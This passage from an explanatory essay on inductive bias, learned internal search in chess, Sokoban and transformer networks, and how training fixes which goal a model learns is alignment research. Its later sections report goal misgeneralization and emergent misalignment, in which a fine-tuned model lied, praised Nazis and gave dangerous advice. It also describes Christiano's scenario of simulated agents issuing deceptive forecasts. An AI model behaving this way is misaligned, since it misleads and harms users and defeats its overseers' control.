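| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 1.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 1.4 |

Pakman and colleagues emphasize that the gap in accuracy generally shrinks as the training set grows. They think this reconciles Peleg and Hein's result with a 2026 study by Yang and colleagues, who used larger training sets and often found that typical random networks did as well as trained ones. Measured by the ratio of error rates instead, gradient descent's advantage still shrinks on Fashion-MNIST but grows on MNIST.

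Without any gradient descent, a typical network that fits 600 MNIST images can reach 75 percent accuracy, compared with 10 percent for guessing. Gradient descent then removes more than half of the remaining errors. The relative size of these two contributions depends on the task and the network. Peleg and Hein, for example, found that widening a network helped only when they trained it, whereas in Pakman and colleagues' experiments wider random networks also did better. These experiments don't establish the proportions for large language models, since GPT-3 had over a million times as many parameters as the largest of Pakman and colleagues' networks.

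### Is it really simplicity?

Many researchers describe these results as a form of Occam's razor. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that this label obscures a change in what "simple" refers to. In classical learning theory, simplicity is a property of a class of rules rather than of individual rules. The guarantees for small classes hold whether or not the world is simple, and they would also hold for a small class of very complicated rules.

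The newer accounts call *individual* functions simple, for example those with a short description or small weights. Whether a function has a short description depends on the language used to describe it, and Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem connecting this kind of simplicity with generalization. They conclude that the bias towards such functions is a substantive assumption about which functions are likely to be right, and that calling it simplicity makes it look like a general principle of method.

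Buzaglo and colleagues' theorem assumes that a narrow network produced the labels, so it does not fill the gap. The compression bound that Goldblum and colleagues used applies to individual networks, but it is tight only when the networks that fit the data can be compressed, which again depends on the data.

*Overfitting has a limitation* makes assumptions only about the data. It proves a bound on the gap between training and test error that holds for models of any size, as long as the data distribution is concentrated enough. But the amount of data required grows exponentially with the distribution's entropy. If a million different examples are equally likely, the bound requires roughly a million training examples, so the training set must already contain much of what the model will encounter.

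Sterkenburg and colleagues are right about the logic. Mingard and colleagues' experiments show that a particular bias helps with particular targets and stops helping when the targets are complex. The bias is real and explains why a network generalizes on data that suit it, but it doesn't explain why so many datasets suit it. Sterkenburg and colleagues consider three possible explanations: the world is simple, people collect and organize data in ways that create simple patterns, or each field has its own kind of structure. They find the first too sweeping to explain much and don't endorse either of the others.

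*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* proposes accessibility in place of simplicity, and this fits the oatmeal network well. Given the network, a function with probability P takes about −log₂ P bits to specify, which is 0.8 bits for "never tasty", 6.2 for "tasty if hot" and 10.9 for "but not both". These numbers measure how easy each function is to reach from this network, so they don't imply that "but not both" is complicated in itself.

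"Accessibility" is a more accurate name for the bias, but experiments have to test whether the accessible functions are the right ones, and the results differ between kinds of data. Goldblum and colleagues found that a network designed for images did well on tabular data. However, a 2025 study by Teney and colleagues, which Sterkenburg and colleagues cite, found that the bias of standard networks was nearly ideal for classifying images but inadequate for some other tasks, including learning from tabular data.

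## Whether training produces internal search

A neural network trained to play chess could choose its moves by stored rules of thumb, or it could trace several lines of play internally and pick the best. The two methods may choose the same moves in every training position and still choose different ones elsewhere. Stored rules work only in positions like the ones that shaped them, whereas a search can work out what to do in a new position. Showing that training favours simple functions would not settle whether it favours networks that search.

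### Why search might pay

Hubinger and colleagues argue that search pays when situations vary a lot. They measure optimization in bits, where each bit halves the set of policies or actions still under consideration. Suppose training can supply P bits in total and the environment contains N kinds of situation, each needing its own policy. If training spends f(x) bits on building a network that can do x bits of searching for itself, it has P − f(x) bits left to spread over the N situations. Each situation then gets

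(P − f(x))/N + x

bits. The x is not divided by N because the network searches afresh in whatever situation it meets.

For example, suppose P is 10,000 and a searcher requires f(x) = x² bits. With ten kinds of situation, the best x is 5, which raises the total for each situation only from 1,000 to 1,002.5. With 200 kinds, the best x is 100, which doubles the total from 50 to 100.

Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model. Its most doubtful assumption is that every situation needs a completely different policy. Goldfeder and colleagues assumed much the same when they argued that breadth is infeasible. The answer to both is that a rule such as "don't leave the queen undefended" is useful in millions of chess positions, so training can use bits to learn it once, not separately for each position.

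Their other main argument is that a general search program can be shorter than a single solution. A route through a maze with 10,000 two-way junctions takes 10,000 bits to write down, while a program that can search any maze may need only a few hundred characters, or a few thousand bits. A training process biased toward short programs might therefore produce the general maze-solver even if the training data contained only one maze.

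johnswentworth gives reasons to expect such a search to accept many different problems. One is that search is recursive. Finding a route from Los Angeles to Seattle involves finding one from Los Angeles to Sacramento, so a procedure that accepts any start and destination can call itself on the parts. Another is that rules of thumb can come from a general recipe, which is to drop most of a problem's constraints and solve what remains. A person planning a trip to the grocery store can start with the calendar, which leaves only a few possible times, and worry about getting frozen food home afterwards. For someone short of time, the same first step works for a holiday or a meeting.

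Ivan Vendrov had previously argued that gradient descent does not select for internal search. In a comment on johnswentworth's essay, he wrote that the point about dropping constraints had changed his mind substantially, but he still rejected the argument from length. johnswentworth had based that argument on the claim that training is more likely to find a policy that leaves many parameters free to vary, the kind of redundancy that made "never tasty" so common in the oatmeal network. Vendrov objected that it should then be possible to shrink a model like GPT-3 by a factor of 10 to 100, but in practice people managed about a factor of two before performance collapsed. Another commenter, Lucius Bushnaq, answered that a model with half its directions free would already occupy a very large region of parameter space.

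Bushnaq's answer deals with the numbers, but it supports a preference for functions that need few *parameters*, and a function that a short program can compute may need many. A program can repeat one instruction a thousand times without getting longer, while a network without loops needs another layer for each repetition.

### What search costs

Searching each time a network runs takes longer than using a stored answer. Hubinger and colleagues expect a penalty on running time to shift the work into training, which would then produce rules of thumb. They also conjecture that the smallest circuit of logic gates that solves a problem can never be a mesa-optimizer. Developers of many systems use far more computation to train a model than to run it, which also favours stored rules. Some tasks, such as tic-tac-toe, need no search because a few simple rules are enough for perfect play.

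Gradient descent also has to be able to reach a search procedure through small improvements. A partial search procedure may be useless, because a list of possible plans has no value without a way to compare them. Hubinger and colleagues expect search to be easier to reach in networks with large capacity and in those with memory that carries over from one step to the next. They also suggest that a network trained to predict people may learn to reason about planning, and could then use that same reasoning to plan.

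### What the no-free-lunch theorem excludes

The no-free-lunch theorem rules out a universal search algorithm, but it doesn't rule out one fitted to the training tasks, because those tasks are far from a uniform sample of all functions.

Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, is an example of a problem set on which search methods can differ in their average performance, because the set is not closed under permutation. On an 8-by-8 board where each square has seven possible states, there are at most 7⁶⁴ levels, or about 10⁵⁴. There are 4¹⁰⁰ possible plans of 100 moves, or about 10⁶⁰, if each move is up, down, left or right. Each level defines a function that gives a plan a score of 1 if it solves the level and 0 otherwise. If some plans succeed and others fail, shuffling the scores among the plans produces at least 10⁶⁰ different functions. That is about a million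 times the number of levels, so most of these functions match no level.

Plans that begin the same way often succeed or fail together, and a searcher can exploit this. Once a box is stuck in a corner away from any target, every continuation fails, so the searcher can reject them all at once. It would do badly on problems where plans with the same beginning had unrelated scores, but Sokoban contains no such problems. Rules of thumb fitted to Sokoban can also beat the average, so the theorem gives no reason to expect a network that searches rather than one that uses such rules, or the reverse.

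### Agents inside the universal mixture

The argument from length is strongest when running time is ignored, as in Solomonoff induction. In 2016 the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that the universal distribution gives weight to programs that contain agents. A short program can encode simple physical laws and simulate the universe they describe. If intelligent beings evolve there, they may work out that someone elsewhere bases decisions on the universal distribution. They could then make the program's output match that person's data until an important moment, and have it print false digits from then on to influence the decision.

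Such a program matters only if its weight is comparable to the honest program's. The honest program has to describe our physical laws and also specify where in the universe the data are, which may take many bits. Christiano thought the beings could save some of those bits by reasoning about which data people would use for important decisions. If they saved 20 bits, their program would start with about a million times the weight of the honest one. When they finally lied, the mixture would give the true digit a probability of about one in a million. The mixture would lose 20 bits, discard the program and recover, as the regret bound guarantees, but the beings might need only one false forecast.

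The main reply is that the saving may not exist. The beings don't know whose data to imitate, and spreading their efforts over a million candidates adds the same 20 bits as naming one of them would. They gain only if they can pick out the important data in fewer bits than a short program without agents can, and nobody knows how to calculate whether they can. The argument has little direct bearing on trained networks, because simulating a universe until life evolves takes vastly more steps than any network performs.

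### What a capable agent must contain

A network that compares plans needs to predict their results. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that any agent competent at a wide enough range of goals contains a predictive model of its environment. Here, "contains" means that the model can be derived from the agent's policy, the rule that turns goals and past events into actions.

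The theorem concerns environments with finitely many states, all visible to the agent and all reachable from one another, and with fixed probabilities. A goal may be a chain of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between such chains. For every goal of this kind, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible. If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, one can then calculate an estimate of P from the policy with an error of at most

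√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, this is about 0.11 when n is 51 and 0.03 when n is 501. Agents that can pursue longer chains of sub-goals must contain more accurate models.

The proof works by giving the agent choices. Suppose we want to know how often a lever opens a door. We ask the agent to commit, with its first action, to whether the lever will work on more than 30 of the next 100 pulls. A competent agent picks the likelier answer. If we change the threshold and note where the agent switches, we learn roughly how often the lever works. Richens and colleagues prove that no such method works on an agent that cares only about the result of its next action, because even a perfect agent of this kind may reveal nothing about the probabilities.

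They also tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the average error still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to less general agents and to agents that see only part of their environment or act partly at random.

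None of this requires the agent to search. An enormous table listing a good action for every goal and history would satisfy the theorem, and the lever test would work just as well on it, because the experimenter does the calculating. Richens and colleagues say they have proved that the policy contains a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. Researchers have to examine a network's internal workings to find out whether it plans.

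### Look-ahead in a chess network

In 2019 Hubinger and colleagues thought that a network trained to play chess well without a hand-written search would plausibly have to learn something like one. Researchers can test this idea on Leela Chess Zero, the strongest neural chess engine. The full engine has a hand-written search, but its policy network proposes a move after one pass through 15 layers, and this network alone has a rating above 2600 on the website Lichess.

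Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, collected about 22,500 puzzles that the network solves but a weaker version does not. In one puzzle, White sacrifices a knight, Black's pawn takes it, and White's rook gives checkmate. For each puzzle, they slightly altered the position, for instance by removing one piece. They then ran the network on the original position, replacing its activations for one square at a time with those from the altered position.

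The network's choice of first move depended unusually heavily on the square where the *third* move would land. Changing that square's activations in one of the later layers reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. Excluding the first move's landing square and the altered square, the largest average reduction for any other square was 0.55. One component of the network often carries information from the third move's landing square back to the first's. Setting a single number in that component to zero, out of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network, reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A simple classifier predicted the third move from the network's activations with 92 percent accuracy.

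These experiments follow one line of play, but a search has to compare several. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found evidence that the same network also processes alternative lines and can handle information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though this depends heavily on the position. The options are sequences of chess moves, and these studies tested the mechanism only on chess.

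The network's goal in selecting moves is less clear. It was trained to predict how often Leela's hand-written search visited each move, so it learned to reproduce the results of a search that people had already built. It is therefore weaker evidence that search arises on its own than its playing strength suggests.

The look-ahead does not always decide the move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the network would choose after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer ranked the winning move first but the network finally chose another. Jenner and colleagues' tests gave similar results on these puzzles, so the look-ahead was working. However, the later layers increasingly favoured safe moves over sacrifices and attacks. When Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the activations to counteract this bias, the network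 solved 71.7 percent of the puzzles.

Leela also has an output that estimates the chance of winning, and in 97 percent of these puzzles the estimate was higher after the winning move than after the move the network chose. A system that picked the move with the highest estimate would have played the winning move in those puzzles. The network seems to combine look-ahead with rules of thumb that usually work.

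### Planning in Sokoban agents

The Sokoban agents learned from reward alone, with no hand-written search to imitate and no built-in model of what their moves would do. They use a recurrent network that repeats its three layers three times before every move. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers to predict, from the network's memory, the direction from which the agent would next step onto each square and the direction in which it would next push a box off that square. Together, these predictions trace out a plan for the whole level.

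Bush and colleagues tested whether the agent acts on the plan by building levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the classifier's pattern for "never" to squares along the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. The table gives the percentage of levels that the agent then solved by the long route, with random patterns of similar size as a control.

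| Layer changed | Agent's own route | Control | Route of a box | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The plans grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets until they meet. If a route proves impossible, the network replaces it with another. Making the agent stand still for five steps before its first move gives it 15 more rounds of computation, during which the plans become more accurate.

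In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) traced much of this process to individual weights in a similar network. The network stores its plan in 59 "path channels", each a map of the board. A high value on a square means, for example, "push the box right from here". Repeatedly erasing the memory of these channels cut the share of levels solved by 57.6 percent, while erasing 37 other channels cut it by 10.5 percent. One set of weights extends a path square by square. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which the same weights carry back along the path until it disappears. When two paths compete, the one with the higher values suppresses the other.

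This is search by most standards, because the network builds several routes for the boxes, drops the ones that fail and selects among the rest. Taufeeque and colleagues describe it as a mesa-optimizer. They identify its objective with the values in the path channels, which reward reaching a target but, unlike the training reward, do not depend on the number of steps. It is debatable whether those values amount to an *explicitly represented* objective, because part of the network's preference among routes is implicit in the search process. The network usually takes the shorter path only because that path is complete first, and the researchers could make it take the longer one.

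The mechanism transfers to unfamiliar levels, but only within the game. Bush and colleagues saw plans form in levels with extra boxes and in levels where walls appeared or vanished partway through. Taufeeque and colleagues' network was trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but it solved a 40-by-40 level after they multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4. The search takes target positions as input, so they can change from level to level. A new aim, such as keeping boxes away from targets, could not be supplied the same way, because the weights make targets attract paths.

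The design of these agents suits the task unusually well. Their memory has the same layout as the board, and the same weights apply at every square, so a rule for extending a path by one square works everywhere. Recurrence probably helps, as Hubinger and colleagues expected, but Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a Sokoban agent without it. They leave open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment.

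### Gradient steps inside a transformer

A network can also search over rules for making predictions. von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, trained transformers to continue sequences of numbers or vectors. In the simplest version, multiplying each item by a hidden matrix gives the next, and the matrix differs between sequences. They suspected that the transformer fits its own matrix Φ to the sequence so far by gradient descent on

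L(Φ) = ½ Σ ‖sₜ₊₁ − Φsₜ‖²,

the squared error of predicting each item from the one before.

For a sequence of ordinary numbers such as 1, 2, 4, Φ is a single number. The loss is ½[(2 − Φ)² + (4 − 2Φ)²], and its slope at Φ = 0 is −10. A gradient step with step size 0.2 moves Φ from 0 to 2, so the prediction for the next number is 2 × 4 = 8. Φ exists only in the transformer's activations.

A network with one layer of simplified attention learned to do almost exactly this. Its outputs matched one gradient step once the researchers fitted the step size and the starting value of Φ. The evidence for standard transformers is less direct. Three- and seven-layer networks made errors very close to those of three and seven steps of a related algorithm, and classifiers could read off that algorithm's intermediate results. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) proves that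 training leads a one-layer simplified network to the one-step solution, but only under a condition on how the sequences begin.

The options here are possible values of Φ, and the objective is accuracy on the sequence so far, which does not concern events outside that sequence. A single gradient step calculates an improvement without comparing alternatives, so Oliver Sourbut's doubts about counting matrix inversion as search apply here too. Taufeeque and colleagues also hold that this is not agentic behaviour.

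The method transfers imperfectly. von Oswald and colleagues gave the trained transformers a list of questions and answers generated by a linear rule, a kind of task they hadn't trained on. The error fell as the list grew, but it stayed higher than it could have been. The networks had been fitted to unbroken sequences, in which every neighbouring pair is an example, so they also used each answer to predict the next question.

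### Planning ahead in language models

Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, but they may settle on a later word in advance. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) describes the best-known example, from work at Anthropic by Lindsey and colleagues in 2025. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model Claude 3.5 Haiku replied, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." Lindsey and colleagues found a representation of "rabbit" that was active before the model wrote the line. When they altered such representations, both the rhyming word and the words leading up to it changed.

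Hanna and Ameisen call something planning only if the model's representation of a later word causes both that word and earlier words that prepare for it. Reading the later word from the activations is not enough, since one could also predict the future output of a program that prints 0, 2, 4, 6 without planning.

One study tested five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In one task, the model completes "Someone who handles financial records is" and has to write "an" if the next word will be "accountant". Only the largest model did this reliably, and the two smallest always wrote "a". Suppressing the internal features for the planned word made the models less likely to write "an" where it was correct. Strengthening those features fivefold greatly improved performance in the cases the models had got wrong.

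The same models planned much less when writing couplets. When Hanna and Ameisen changed the features for the rhyme at the end of the first line, the larger models ended the second line with a new rhyme about 40 percent of the time. The middle of the line also changed, but it suited the new rhyme no better than the original wording had. The models mostly began the line without planning for the rhyme and looked back for it near the end. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that models have a separate mechanism for each planning skill, learned when it reduces the training loss enough, rather than a single planner. This is evidence against the reusable search johnswentworth expected, at least in models of this size.

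Other researchers find planning more widely. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports that steering the activations of 23 open models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, changed both the rhyme and the words before it. The two results may be compatible, because a line can change without preparing for the new rhyme. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) also distinguishes between information that researchers can only read from a model's activations and information that affects what the model writes.

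In all these cases the goal is a particular word or rhyme, and Hanna and Ameisen's experiments show the model preparing for it without comparing several complete lines. The Sokoban agents do much more than this. But these models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and within the Qwen family planning increased with model size.

Search can also arise in a transformer when the training data demonstrate it. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) constructs a transformer that explores a network of connected points by depth-first search, following one branch to its end before backing up. With k layers it can look 1 + 2^(k − 3) steps ahead, which is five steps for five layers and 129 for ten. Gradient-based training can reach this solution, so having to improve in small steps does not always prevent a model from learning search, but the proof requires carefully chosen written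 examples of the reasoning. Standard training on ordinary text puts less pressure on a model to plan, because a model that writes "a" where "an" was needed receives the correct word and continues from there. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning may add pressure to plan, because the model has to continue from its own mistakes.

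## How inductive bias settles which goal a model learns

In Hubinger and colleagues' maze example, the training data fit both the goals "reach a door" and "reach something red". The data don't determine which goal the model learns, just as, in the problem of off-training-set error, they don't determine the labels of unseen inputs.

Suppose a robot starts in the middle of a corridor of five squares, one of which holds a coin. A goal assigns a target square to each possible position of the coin. "Reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" are two such goals, and there are 5⁵ = 3,125 in all. In training, the coin always lies at the right-hand end, and the robot earns a reward for stopping there. This fixes the target for one coin position and leaves the other four open, so 5⁴ = 625 goals earn full reward. If the robot is equally likely to have learned any of these 625 goals, then when the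 coin is at the left-hand end, it is equally likely to head for any of the five squares.

Now suppose the learner considers only two goals, with a prior probability of 1/4 for "reach the coin" and 3/4 for "reach the right-hand end". Both predict every rewarded move with certainty, so after training the probability of "reach the coin" is

(1/4 × 1) / (1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 1) = 1/4.

The probability that the robot's goal is to reach the coin is still 1/4 after a million episodes. When the coin is on the far left, the robot ignores it three times in four. A learner with the opposite prior would ignore it one time in four after identical training. One training episode with the coin on the left would have ruled out the wrong goal.

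*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives a general definition of this situation, calling training ambiguous between two objectives if they have the same optimal policies in all the training conditions. It also includes a lemma that such training may produce an agent that optimizes the wrong objective in other conditions. Assigning a probability to that outcome requires knowing the learner's inductive bias.

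### Splitting behaviour into preferences and planning

Moving the coin resolves the ambiguity in the corridor. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes an ambiguity that remains even if an observer knows what a person would do in every possible situation. The paper models the person as a reward function R, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy, π = p(R). The planner includes all the person's biases and mistakes.

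Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. They prove this by choosing a planner that outputs the policy whatever the reward. For example, someone who always picks hot oatmeal may like it and choose well, dislike it and choose badly every time, or have no preference and act from habit. Without assumptions about the planner, a machine that tries to serve this person has no safe policy, because whatever it does, its shortfall under some reward function is at least half the largest possible shortfall.

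A preference for simple explanations is the usual way around a no-free-lunch theorem, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it fails here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program. Running a planner on its reward function yields the policy, so the policy's shortest program is at most slightly longer than that of any pair that fits. A few more instructions turn the policy's program into any of these absurd pairs:

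- a planner that follows π regardless, with a reward of 0 for everything
- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else
- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else.

All of these planner-reward pairs are therefore close to the shortest possible explanation. Counting running time as well as length doesn't help, because a planner that ignores rewards runs as fast as the policy itself. Every pair (p, R) also has a reversed version (−p, −R), where −p flips the sign of the reward before planning. The reversed pair produces the same behaviour and is about as long. If R is what the person wants, a machine that adopted −R would work against it.

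The argument's last step is the conjecture that the true pair is much longer than the absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that the true pair would have to specify the strength of every bias and explain, for example, why irrelevant digits shift what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People's judgments of what is rational also vary between cultures, and even with the order of the questions.

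These points show that the true pair is complicated, but not that anything simpler produces the same behaviour. If people act as they do because they have wants and imperfect methods of pursuing them, the shortest program for their behaviour might compute those wants and methods. The absurd pairs would then need that program plus extra instructions, and every 10 extra bits would cut a pair's weight by a factor of about 1,000. The conjecture's supporting arguments would also seem to count against preferring simple theories in physics. One could describe the universe with an empty starting state and a single law listing everything that ever happens, but few physicists would give up that preference as a result.

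This reply is weaker against the reversed pair. Flipping two signs might add only three bits, which gives odds of eight to one, and which pair is longer may depend on the programming language. The reply also assumes that wants and planning are separate parts of the mind. If they are entangled, the shortest program may not separate them where people would want. Although the theorem is proven, the conjecture is still open. Even so, the reversed pair alone is enough to make simplicity an unreliable guide to what someone wants.

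All the planner-reward pairs predict the same behaviour, but the choice between them matters to anyone who wants to satisfy a person's preferences or know what a system would do if its planning improved. For example, a good planner with reward R and a perverse planner with reward −R act alike, but correcting the perverse planner would make it pursue −R.

### Assumptions that break the tie

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, give the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. An observer who assumes the student plans well would conclude that the student wanted to miss it. Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data instead, assuming that a person plans the same way in similar tasks. This assumption cannot rule out the opposite rewards paired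 with a planner that minimizes them, because that pair fits the behavior in every task. They therefore also assumed either that the person is close to optimal or that the observer already knows the person's rewards in some tasks. Learning the planner worked better than assuming the wrong one, but they had to represent it with a neural network, and the network's inaccuracy hurt performance far more than learning the planner helped.

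Knowing both the planner and the policy is not always enough to deduce the reward, although *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) claims that it is. If the planner ignores rewards, the policy will be the same whatever they are. Even with a sensible planner, the policy may not determine every reward. With ten situations and four actions there are 40 rewards to find, but a policy that acts partly at random supplies only 30 independent numbers, because the four probabilities in each situation add up to 1. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a unique answer therefore requires further restrictions, and that economists and machine learning researchers choose different ones. A wrong restriction can fit the observed behaviour perfectly and still give wrong predictions when circumstances change. The problem is worse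 for people who discount the future more steeply at first than later on. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that these people's behaviour generally doesn't provide enough information to work out which policy would be best for them.

An observer can also look at how the agent reaches its decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and judge from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and judge from his confidence that he has the better hand. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand, but Alice's algorithm would show whether she was relying on the cards or on Bob's manner. This works only if the observer knows what the parts of the algorithm represent, and researchers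 have to discover that in a neural network.

### Coins, cheese and coloured shapes

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2021) describes an agent trained to play a video game called CoinRun. The agent starts on the left and must dodge enemies and obstacles to collect a coin. In training the coin was always at the right-hand end, so the agent could succeed by learning either to get the coin or to reach the end. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still got through the level but typically ran past the coin to the end. In another game, a mouse learned to reach cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse still went to that corner. This is *goal misgeneralization*, in which a model stays competent in a new situation but pursues a different goal from the intended one.

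Placing the coin at random in some training levels made the failure less common. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins spread over only the rightmost 20 percent of the level went on to collect them anywhere. Those training levels also fit a goal such as "reach the coin if it is near the right-hand end, and otherwise run to the end". The network's bias evidently favoured the simpler goal of reaching the coin wherever it was, which helped in this case.

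Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, measured such biases more systematically. They trained 108 agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, such as a red cross. Most of the agents then trained on a second object. Brown and Young tested every agent on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 mazes per pair. They fitted a single score to each object for each agent, and these scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in 89.7 percent of held-out pairs. The agents' preferences were therefore fairly consistent, although they had never had to choose between two rewarded objects during training. Shape usually influenced their choices more than colour, and preferences from the first stage often persisted after the second.

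Brown and Young explain this with a small model of training. In a simplified form, an object's value is the sum of its features' values. Training raises the values of the rewarded object's features until their total reaches a fixed level, and each feature gains in proportion to the square of its *salience*, or how readily the network learns from it. If the level is 5 and shape is twice as salient as colour, training on red crosses gives "cross" a value of 4 and "red" a value of 1. The network then chooses a blue cross over a red diamond with probability 1/(1 + e⁻³), or about 95 percent, even though each object shares one feature with the training goal.

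Suppose the agent next trains on black crosses. They already have a value of 4, so training adds only 1 more. "Cross" rises to 4.8 and "black" to 0.2, while "red" stays at 1. The agent would choose a red cross over a black one about 69 percent of the time, although its latest training rewarded only black crosses.

The full model also allows training on one feature to affect the value of another, and it predicted the agents' choices better than the alternatives Brown and Young tried. But a version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order explains only a small part of the differences. Brown and Young used one type of network, one maze game and one random seed per agent. Different features may be salient for other networks.

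### Aims, strategies and skills

A bias over goals affects where an agent tries to end up, while a bias over strategies affects how it tries to get there. Two agents that both seek the coin may handle an enemy differently, one by jumping over it and the other by waiting for it to pass, but both will follow the coin if it moves.

The CoinRun agent may have the goal of reaching the right-hand end, or only a habit of moving right. A wall that forced a detour to the left would help distinguish the two, because an agent with only the habit would keep pushing against it. *CoinRun* (2023) compares the trained agent with a program that moves or jumps to the right at random. The trained agent did only 3.63 percent better, and that advantage might come entirely from avoiding monsters and lava. In one level it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it. The mouse is better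 evidence of a goal, since reaching the corner of an unfamiliar maze usually requires detours. But neither experiment shows that the network contains an explicit objective, which Hubinger and colleagues require of a mesa-optimizer. The mouse could also reach the corner by following rules of thumb for mazes, and Brown and Young's scores describe their agents' choices but don't show that the networks compute them.

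A strategy that a model has learned can also start to look like a goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes an agent that always succeeded when it had to fetch a key to unlock a door on the way to its goal. In other tests, a key that served no purpose still influenced its behaviour. The suggested explanation is that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

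Nearly every training episode exercises an agent's skills, so they probably carry over more reliably than its aims. The robot in the corridor must walk whichever of the 625 goals it has, and it loses reward if it walks badly. Its aim affects the reward only in episodes where the possible goals require different behavior, and training included none. The environment also keeps correcting skills after training. An agent that walks into a wall can notice and try another way, but nothing stops it when it is heading for the wrong place.

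It is hard to tell how strong this tendency is. Researchers call a failure goal misgeneralization only if the agent remains competent, so the published examples leave out agents that lost both their skills and the intended goal.

### A narrow fault that spreads

In language models, a narrow goal and a very broad one can fit the same training data. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) OpenAI's finished GPT-4o model on coding tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. This effect is called *emergent misalignment*.

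*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarizes two controls from the original study. Training on secure code did not produce the effect, and neither did training on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. The educational control suggests that the model learned from what the answers implied about the assistant's intentions as well as from the flawed code.

In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models on 13 training sets known to cause the effect. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and discrimination, and left out questions from the same field as the training data. Control models trained on the same prompts with good answers showed almost no effect. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment often differed greatly in which behaviours had increased, which makes it unlikely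 that they had all acquired the same harmful goal.

### Why the broad solution may be easier to learn

Examples of bad medical advice fit both "give bad advice" and "give bad advice about medicine". Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, cite a 2026 study by Soligo and colleagues that found the general solution much easier to reach, based on measures of efficiency and stability. Zhang and colleagues looked for a narrower solution by training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice with different learning-rate schedules. No schedule gave clearly better behaviour on other subjects at an equal or lower training loss. They tested only one model and one dataset, and they acknowledge that the runs may all have ended in the same region of parameter space.

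One explanation is that the model already contains the broad solution. A language model learns to imitate many kinds of writer, including malicious ones. Strengthening a malicious one may take a smaller change than learning to be harmful about only one subject. In Ebtekar and colleagues' terms, the broad solution would be more accessible. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes supporting evidence from OpenAI researchers, who found a "toxic persona" feature in a model's activations. Strengthening the feature caused misalignment, and weakening it suppressed misalignment.

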